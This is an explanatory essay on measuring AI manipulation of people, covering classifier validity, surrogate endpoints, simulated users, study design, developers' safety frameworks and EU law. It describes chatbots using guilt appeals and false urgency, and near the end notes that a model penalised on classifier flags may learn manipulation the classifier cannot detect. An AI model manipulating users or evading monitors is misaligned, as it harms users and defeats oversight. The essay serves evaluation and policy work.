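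Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

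Researchers could run a similar check on manipulation classifiers without any new participants. They would score the same transcripts with several classifiers, a profanity detector and a word count. The manipulation scores should agree with one another more than they agree with profanity or length. It would help to use classifiers built on different language models, whereas the nine scores that Shen and colleagues tested all came from GPT-4o.

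Disagreement between the classifiers wouldn't prove that any of them was wrong. One might accurately detect hidden influence and another open pressure, in which case their scores would need different names.

### Conversations, cues and models

Criterion validity also depends on what researchers compare:

- **Conversations:** do people change their minds more in conversations with higher scores?
- **Cues:** do the kinds of wording that raise the score also change minds?
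- **Models or versions:** do models with higher average scores have larger effects on people?

Shen and colleagues compared conversations, whereas Akbulut and colleagues looked at individual cues and found that some were associated with more belief change and others with less. None of the cues was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating. Combining such cues into a total score could hide effects in both directions.

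A developer deciding whether to release a new version has to compare versions. Evidence from conversations with one model can be misleading for this purpose, as an invented example shows:

| | Conversations flagged | Average shift if flagged | Average shift if not flagged | Average shift overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 7 points | 4 points | 4.9 points |
| Model B | 15% | 11 points | 8 points | 8.5 points |
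| Model C | 5% | 14 points | 11 points | 11.2 points |

For every model, beliefs shift 3 points more in flagged conversations than in the rest, so the classifier would help a developer choose which of a model's conversations to investigate. But the model with the fewest flags shifts beliefs the most, perhaps because its arguments are persuasive without appeals to guilt or fear. Flag counts would therefore mislead a developer trying to choose the least influential model.

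Few studies include enough models to test whether those with higher average classifier scores also have larger effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, and Shen and colleagues tested one with a small replication on another. If a study of six models found a correlation of 0.6 between average scores and effects on people, the 95% interval would run from −0.41 to 0.95, which is too wide to establish even that the correlation is positive. With 19 models and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.20 to 0.83.

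Even these intervals are too narrow if several models come from the same family, because related models tend to behave alike. Desai and colleagues studied 53 models from 31 families, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single models.

A study needs about 20 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in Shen and colleagues' study, testing each model on 400 people gives its average shift a standard error of 1.1 points. That is precise enough if the models' real effects have a standard deviation of about 3 points, but 20 models would need 8,000 people.

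Using an existing experiment would be much cheaper than running a new one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) have already measured how persuasive 19 models are. Anyone with access to the transcripts could run a manipulation classifier on them and compare each model's score with its measured persuasiveness.

### A test from medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. A trial of a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure after two months, although patients care more about strokes and heart attacks. Blood pressure here is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that takes the place of the target outcome. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending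 on the field and the definition. They warn that surrogates can mislead researchers about a treatment's benefits and provide too little information about its harms.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict test of whether a measure deserves the name. It amounts to four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the target outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
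3. The target outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among people with the same surrogate history, the target outcome is the same whether or not they had the treatment.

The last condition requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If a drug lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart directly, treated patients will have more heart attacks than untreated patients with the same blood pressure. Blood pressure then fails this condition, even though it predicts heart attacks well.

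A cue rate passes only if people who received the same cues changed their minds equally often, whichever version of the chatbot they talked to. That looks unlikely in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments. The chatbot that was not instructed to manipulate used less than a third as many cues as the version that was, but it had most of that version's advantage over the information cards.

According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, Prentice's test sets a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A less strict approach is to estimate how much of the effect a surrogate accounts for. If a chatbot moves people 10 points more than the control does, but only 6 points more among people with the same surrogate score, the surrogate accounts for about 40% of the effect. This estimate can be wrong if people's resistance to persuasion affected both the score and the outcome.

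A surrogate that works for one treatment can fail for another, according to *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*. Each new AI model or training method is in effect a new treatment, so a classifier that works well for chatbots that use guilt could fail for a later version that relies on misleading statistics.

In *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues use data from five schizophrenia trials and report separate results for individual patients and for whole trials. Studies of manipulation classifiers could likewise report separate results for individual conversations and for whole models. Manyara and colleagues advise researchers who use a surrogate to consider collecting the target outcome as well. A developer could follow that advice by repeating the human experiment from time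 to time, even after a classifier has passed validation.

### The analysis

The main outcome should be the shift toward the chatbot's goal. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* gives a simple formula:

goal-directed shift = (rating after − rating before) × *s*

Here *s* is +1 if the chatbot argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against it.

The chatbot in that study argued for the statement with people who started at 50 or below, and against it with everyone else. Any drift toward the middle of the scale therefore counted as persuasion, including regression to the mean. Researchers could subtract regression to the mean by using the control group, whose members might rate a statement about social media but then discuss whether dogs are better than cats. Researchers can score these people with the value of *s* that the chatbot would have had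 if it had argued about the statement.

The next step is to forecast each person's shift in belief from their starting rating and the topic, without the classifier. Researchers then add the classifier's score and check whether the forecasts improve for people whose data they didn't use to fit the model. If the share of variance explained rises from 13% to 14%, the score has a correlation of about 0.11 with the first forecast's errors.

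The forecast of belief change should include the topic, because the topic can make a cue seem predictive even when the cue has no effect, as in the public broadcasting example. The number of factual claims is another simple competing predictor, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was correlated with persuasion.

Researchers should report the raw correlation as well as any version corrected for unreliable ratings.

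One strong test is to set the classifier's threshold using policy and finance conversations and then apply it to health conversations. Testing on different people from the same experiment isn't enough, because they discussed the same topics with the same chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues' results varied between countries as well as domains, so the classifier should also pass a test in a country whose data wasn't used to set the threshold.

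Preregistration, publishing the plan before collecting the data, prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. Shen and colleagues' study had nine scores, two versions of belief shift and six experimental conditions, which allow 108 correlations. If none of the scores predicted anything, about five correlations would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

### How many people a study needs

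The required sample size depends on whether researchers want to detect a correlation or a difference between groups. Both calculations below use 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

For a correlation of 0.10 between classifier scores and belief shifts:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(0.10))² + 3 ≈ 780 conversations

The arctanh function puts correlations on a scale where their margin of error depends only on the sample size. For a correlation this small, it hardly changes the number.

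The earlier estimate of roughly 850 people per group, for detecting a 3-point difference when shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, comes from a similar formula:

*n* per group = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 22 / 3)² ≈ 843 people

A two-group experiment would therefore need about 1,700 people. Asking three questions about the belief instead of one would reduce that number. If each rating has a random error of 10 points and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the shifts would fall from 22 to 18.7, and the experiment would need about 1,220 people.

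Running the original two-group experiment separately in three domains and three countries would take about 15,000 people, compared with 10,101 in Akbulut and colleagues' study. Showing that the effect differs by 3 points between two countries would require larger groups, with about 1,700 people in each of four, because the errors in both estimates add up.

### Simulated users

Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot used manipulative cues at least twice as often with users simulated by language models as with real users, so simulated users may be a poor substitute, even though they would be far cheaper.

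Each simulated user had one of four personas, combining low or high expertise with low or high resistance. The instructions for the low-resistance personas described them as tending to accept the chatbot's advice. This is a sensible way to produce varied conversations, but such a user giving in reveals little about whether a person would.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do better when given information about real people. In the study, 391 people in the UK used a five-point scale to rate their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments about them. Six language models then each simulated every participant, given that person's demographics, personality, starting opinion and the comments they had read.

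Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average final opinion. GPT-5-Mini's average was closest to the human one because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average. All six models' opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

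When the models had to infer people's starting opinions from demographics and personality, they got both the starting and the final opinions wrong. This is a serious problem for testing before release, because a developer doesn't know future users' starting opinions.

Simulated users may also weigh persuasive cues differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people on an online forum who confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A simulation could therefore underestimate the effect of appeals to guilt and fear, which are among the main tactics a manipulation classifier is designed to detect.

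*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in conversations between real people and chatbots in its own small sample, and also in 750 earlier debates with real people. Neither result shows that the appeals caused people to resist, but a simulated user who is swayed by credentials could still make a chatbot look more persuasive than one that works better on real people.

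The same study tested simulated users with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". When a plain language model played the user, its belief sometimes shifted sharply in response. Its belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92%, even though the persuader kept repeating that the proposition was false. GPT-5's actual arguments against censorship hardly changed that belief.

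Against this kind of simulated user, the repeating persuader ranked second out of six in average persuasion, ahead of four current models. It ranked last against another simulated user, which had an explicit network of related beliefs that it updated after each message. A ranking of chatbots can therefore depend on how the user is simulated.

The belief network seems more realistic than the plain model, but the evidence is limited. A language model rated the belief network's conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100), but it may fail to detect some differences. The belief network's average error in simulating what real people had done was only slightly smaller than the plain model's (0.143 against 0.145).

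The choice of model also matters. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had six models answer yes-or-no questions, then used false information to try to change their answers. Average resistance ranged from 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B to 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3%, compared with 32.5% for the version ten times its size.

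Before using a simulated user to measure influence, researchers should validate it the same way they would a classifier, by checking whether it ranks chatbots in the same order as people do. Until then, it is most useful for finding examples of manipulative wording and trying out an experiment before recruiting participants.

### Asking people what they found persuasive

Another shortcut is to ask people how convincing or helpful a message was, instead of measuring whether it changed their beliefs. Researchers distinguish this *perceived* effectiveness from *actual* effectiveness. Akbulut and colleagues collected related ratings, which can be set beside the chatbot's measured effects. These are the results for the version without instructions to manipulate:

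| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable (1 to 5) | 4.32 | 4.06 | 2.78 |
| Helpful (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 3.90 | 2.71 |
| Odds ratio for strengthened belief | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Odds ratio for flipped belief | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |

People liked the health chatbot least, and it was also the least effective. But they rated the policy chatbot above the finance one, even though the finance chatbot had a much larger advantage over the cards. This may be partly because the cards differed between domains, and a chatbot can be helpful without being convincing. The ratings would still have been a poor way to decide which domain needed the most attention.

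Average ratings can also hide a lot of disagreement. Pohl and colleagues asked participants to rank comments, and some people put a comment first that others put last. The language models agreed with one another about which comments were convincing much more than the participants did. A panel of LLM judges might therefore give very consistent persuasiveness scores that match the judgments of few actual readers.

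Researchers could use ratings of perceived effectiveness to discard weak messages before an experiment. To justify replacing the experiment with these ratings, they would have to show that messages with higher ratings also change more beliefs.

### The ethics of changing beliefs to measure them

These experiments change people's beliefs on purpose. Researchers usually hide the chatbot's goal because people who know it beforehand respond differently.

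Shen and colleagues treated their study as authorised deception. Participants agreed to the procedure without knowing about the hidden incentive, and learned about it in a debriefing. The researchers excluded illegal activity and topics such as self-harm, and an ethics board approved the study. A Google DeepMind review board chaired by independent academics oversaw Akbulut and colleagues' study. Because the funds and supplements in that study were invented, no participant risked their savings or took an unsuitable supplement.

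These precautions limit what the experiments can show. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their data may underestimate manipulation when more is at stake. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need study. People in a crisis may be the easiest to harm, but it would be hard to justify manipulating them to test a classifier.

Researchers should also check that the debriefing works by asking participants for a third rating afterwards. Costello and colleagues' debriefing worked, but it included a full rebuttal conversation, and a written notice might be much less effective.

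Debriefing also makes it hard to measure how long an effect lasts. Researchers who debrief participants immediately can't find out how long the belief would have lasted, but if they wait a month, participants may act on it in the meantime. Waiting is easier to defend when the belief is accurate or has little practical importance, but results from studies of such beliefs may not apply to harmful manipulation.

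A study that is too small also raises an ethical problem, because researchers deceive participants with little chance of learning anything. With 50 people in each group, they would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the 3-point difference in the earlier example.

The data could also help someone build a more manipulative chatbot. A developer could use a good belief-shift predictor as the reward in training, so that the chatbot learned to write messages predicted to change minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* recommends safeguards for anyone who uses such tools to optimise a system, including human oversight and limits on the system's strategies. Research teams could reduce the risk further by keeping their transcripts private, running other people's classifiers on them and publishing only the results.

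## What developers and regulators measure, and what each measure can show

AI companies already have to decide whether a model is too manipulative to release, and not all of them use experiments with people to decide. Google DeepMind (2025), which has published the most detailed approach, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said at the time that its new tests for this risk included human participants.

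### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing about them. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. The change must also be large enough to add expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. That baseline helps explain why the control group in the company's experiments reads information cards.

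This definition concerns effects on people, so a model could make frequent guilt appeals without reaching the level. It also concerns misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate others. For weapons and AI research, version 3.1 has a second, lower tier for significant but less than severe harm. It has no such tier for manipulation, and a companion app that makes a few thousand users miserable would probably fall below the level.

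Google DeepMind applies the threshold in four steps:

1. It runs "early warning evaluations" before the first external release of a new frontier model.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets low enough to give notice before a model reaches the critical level.
3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. They may add safeguards, or change the alert threshold if they think the model is still far away.
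4. If a model reaches the critical level, the company needs a safety case before releasing it, meaning a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews the argument.

Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches this level, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has other defences. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This matters because the company can respond to an alert by moving the threshold, as step three shows.

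### The Gemini reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers tests of both propensity and efficacy, but the company mainly used efficacy to decide whether the model was near the critical level. The propensity test counted manipulative cues in simulated conversations and in transcripts from the human study. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not the researchers had instructed it to persuade.

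The efficacy test, a forerunner of Akbulut and colleagues' larger study, had 610 participants in the UK. Both models influenced participants significantly more than the cards did on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come near the alert threshold. It also reported seeing no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective.

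That last finding doesn't rule out that the new model was several percentage points more persuasive. Of the 610 participants, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read the cards. If the 421 were split equally between the two models, each model had about 210 participants. For an outcome that half of them show, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 210), or about 10 percentage points.

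Whether a few points would matter depends on the kind of harm. They would matter little to one person choosing a supplement, but 2% of 50 million voters is a million people. The framework requires a "substantial" change in beliefs, so it is unclear how it would apply to a model with a small effect on a very large number of people. Outsiders cannot check how far below the alert threshold the model was, because the report gives no figure for the threshold.

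External testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and a classifier flagged few of the replies as overtly harmful. This test measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, so it can't show whether a compliant reply would persuade anyone, or how the model treats a user who asks for ordinary advice.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses the model against the critical level for manipulation and again includes independent testing. The assessment runs to about 11 pages, compared with three for everything on manipulation in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The chapter on safeguards against misuse covers cyberattacks and weapons but not manipulation.

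### OpenAI, Anthropic and others

OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion but later removed it. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical on persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated high or critical after safeguards.

Over the next year or so, OpenAI based the persuasion rating on quite different kinds of evidence:

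- For GPT-4o, it measured changes in people's political opinions. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professionally written articles, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model just inside "medium".
- For o1, it had people rate the model's arguments against replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. This measures perceived effectiveness, not belief change.
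- It also used MakeMePay, in which one language model tries to get another to hand over money. The outcome is a payment, but nobody real makes it.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its risk framework and dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked. The revised framework covered risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies, investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave. The Model Spec tells a model not to steer users toward its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

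The change replaced a threshold for what a model could do to people with rules about how it should treat them. Tests of whether a model follows such rules measure its propensity. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its routine safety tests, which grade the model's replies, not their effects on users.

Anthropic never set a persuasion threshold. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to include. Earlier that year, it had tested persuasion on people and found that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones. In later system cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), it relies on automated audits instead. One model plays the user, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving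 or flattering the user. Anthropic uses these scores to help judge whether the model is well behaved, but they don't measure how many real users would be deceived.

Other developers assess manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as a dangerous capability, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, rather than as model misbehaviour. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk.

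| Test | Kind of measure | Threshold it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: cues in simulated and real conversations | Propensity | None directly |
| Google DeepMind: experiment with information cards | Human outcome | Alert threshold for manipulation |
| OpenAI: political opinions, for GPT-4o | Human outcome | Persuasion rating, until April 2025 |
| OpenAI: MakeMePay | Simulated outcome | Persuasion rating, until April 2025 |
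| Anthropic: automated audits | Propensity, with simulated users | No persuasion threshold |

Two companies can therefore both report that they tested a model for manipulation, even though their results are barely comparable. If Anthropic found less deception in its audits of a new Claude model and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini's influence in its experiment, no one could tell from those results which model was more likely to change someone's mind. King writes that Google DeepMind has released everything needed to repeat its human studies, so other developers could at least run the same test.

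### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has four parts, and a system must meet all of them:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
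3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) has similar conditions on behaviour and harm, but concerns systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Outcomes do distinguish illegal manipulation from legal manipulation, but the first condition is about technique. If a chatbot gave honest and complete reasons for a risky investment and a customer lost money on it, the loss alone would not bring the chatbot under this ban. A manipulation classifier can help assess the first condition, but a false deadline that changed nobody's decision would not meet the third and fourth, even if the company meant it to distort people's choices.

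The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities are likely to follow them. Under the guidelines, there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, an authority should look at how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms accumulate.

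The guidelines also address whether a chatbot can manipulate without having intentions, a question philosophers have found difficult. In the Commission's view, a system can meet the first condition even if no one designed it to manipulate, for example by learning manipulative techniques from its training data. A company therefore couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that it never asked the system to use guilt appeals.

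The second condition covers a system's aim as well as its effect. If a chatbot were instructed to frighten customers into buying, investigators might establish the aim from that instruction without measuring anyone's beliefs. They would still need evidence about the decisions customers then made and about the harm.

### When is harm "reasonably likely"?

The Act doesn't specify a probability, and one would be hard to choose. Suppose, for example, that a lender randomly assigns customers either to a chatbot that uses false urgency to sell expensive loans or to a version that gives the same facts without the pressure.

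| | False urgency | Same facts, no pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who take the loan | 12% | 7% |

The false urgency led an extra 5 in 100 customers to borrow. If 30% of those extra borrowers get into serious debt, it seriously harms 1.5 in 100 customers, or about 1,500 in 100,000. Any one customer is unlikely to suffer serious harm, so whether harm is "reasonably likely" depends on whether an authority looks at each customer or at all of them. The ban applies to harm to a person or a group of persons, and the guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, so there is a good argument for looking at all of them.

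One borrower would find it much harder to prove that the false urgency caused her to take the loan. Of every 12 people who borrowed after seeing it, 7 would probably have borrowed anyway. If the pressure didn't put anyone off, the chance that it caused her to borrow is 5 in 12, or 42%, and a court that required more than 50% would reject her claim. The same data could still be convincing evidence against the lender.

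The law concerns decisions a person would not otherwise have taken, so the comparison group needs a version with the same facts and the same offer. None of the large experiments described so far has quite this comparison. Akbulut and colleagues come closest, but their two chatbots may have differed in more than manipulative cues.

Researchers can't ethically cause serious debt to measure it, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that minor harm to many people can add up to large harm to society. An authority would have to combine small-stakes experiments showing that the technique changes decisions, company records showing how often customers received it, and data on debts or complaints showing what happened afterwards.

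Companies may already hold the best evidence of the first kind. Many test new wording by showing it to a random subset of their users, as in the loan example. An authority that obtained the results would have evidence from an experiment on actual customers, with real money involved. A classifier's flags would help the authority decide which tests to ask for.

### The Code of Practice

The Act also regulates the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever product they end up in. Developers can comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

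The Code's definition concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition is much closer to Google DeepMind's critical level than to Article 5. A chatbot that persuaded one lonely man to give away his savings might break Article 5, but it would fall under the Code's definition only if the model made this possible on a large scale.

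Under the Code, developers set their own risk levels and may choose among several kinds of test, including benchmarks, simulations and studies with people. A signatory could therefore try to meet its obligations with a cue classifier and simulated users. Both have matched human outcomes poorly so far, so they would provide weak evidence about whether a model can change the beliefs of a large population. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could reasonably ask for a human experiment whenever a company claims that its model's influence is low.

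### What government bodies report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries backed, summarises evidence for governments without recommending particular policies. It found that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments. It also found documented cases of people using AI to manipulate others in the real world, but not widespread use. These findings are compatible because experiments and incident reports measure different things. A model can persuade people who are paid to talk to it for ten minutes and still be of little use to a propagandist who can't get anyone to talk to it.

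The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has concentrated on measuring effects on people. Its researchers took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 models and in their later comparison with professional canvassers. Those studies give governments good estimates of how persuasive AI can be when someone tries to make it persuasive. Neither study counted manipulative cues, so governments can't use the results to decide which wording to ban.

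### Which measure for which purpose

| Use | Suitable measure | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Cue rates to find problems early, then a human experiment on the version for release | That a fall in cues means a fall in influence |
| Live monitoring | A classifier tested on similar conversations, with people checking a sample of flagged and unflagged replies | That a flagged user changed her mind, or that an unflagged one did not |
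| Warnings to users | An experiment that randomly assigns the warnings, including on an honest chatbot | That the message would have worked without a warning |
| Legal proof | Records of the technique and its aim, a randomised comparison with the same facts, and data on harm | That a particular person was harmed because the average person was affected |
| Comparing models | The same human experiment for every model, with the same topics and control group | That the ranking holds for other subjects, countries or later versions |

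Live monitoring is the hardest case because a company can't ask millions of users to rate their beliefs before and after every conversation. It could invite a small random sample to do so. By the earlier estimate, about 850 users of the ordinary chatbot and 850 users of a version with a new instruction would be enough to detect a 3-point difference. The company could use the classifier to look for unusual conversations and the sample to check whether the new instruction was changing people's minds.

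Warnings need their own test because they can protect users, as Smith and colleagues' labels did, even if the classifier that triggers them poorly predicts whether a message influences people.

### Should companies act on wording alone?

Manipulative wording may be worth stopping even if it changes nobody's mind, because trying to manipulate someone is itself a wrong (a "process harm"), just as attempted fraud is wrong even when it fails. Developers can also check for such wording before release, when there are no users to study.

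Researchers can't ethically manipulate people in a crisis, so experiments can't measure how manipulation affects them. An average effect close to zero among paid volunteers doesn't rule out a large effect on someone who is suicidal or newly bereaved. For these users, a company has to judge the chatbot by what it writes. Users lose very little if the company removes false deadlines and made-up reasons to feel guilty from the chatbot's replies, since hardly anyone needs them.

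The case for measuring impact is that a company that measures wording can focus its effort in the wrong place. If Google DeepMind had set its threshold by counting cues, Gemini 3 Pro would have looked more dangerous than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the experiment found no significant difference in their influence. A cue count would also miss a chatbot that misled people with accurate facts.

A developer who penalises a model during training whenever a classifier flags its replies will get fewer flags, but the model may learn to manipulate in ways the classifier can't detect. Its influence on people could then stay the same or grow while cue rates fell, and only an experiment with people would reveal this.

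Measuring how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs can't replace judging how it persuades them, because persuading people of the truth also changes their beliefs. A company that tried to minimise influence would make its chatbot worse at correcting users' mistakes, and a strict limit on belief change could stop the chatbot from giving a smoker a good reason to quit.

A company can justify a rule against guilt appeals and false urgency without outcome data, just as a shop can tell its staff not to lie without running a trial first. The company needs outcome data if it claims that its model has become less influential, or if a regulator wants to know how many people the model has harmed.
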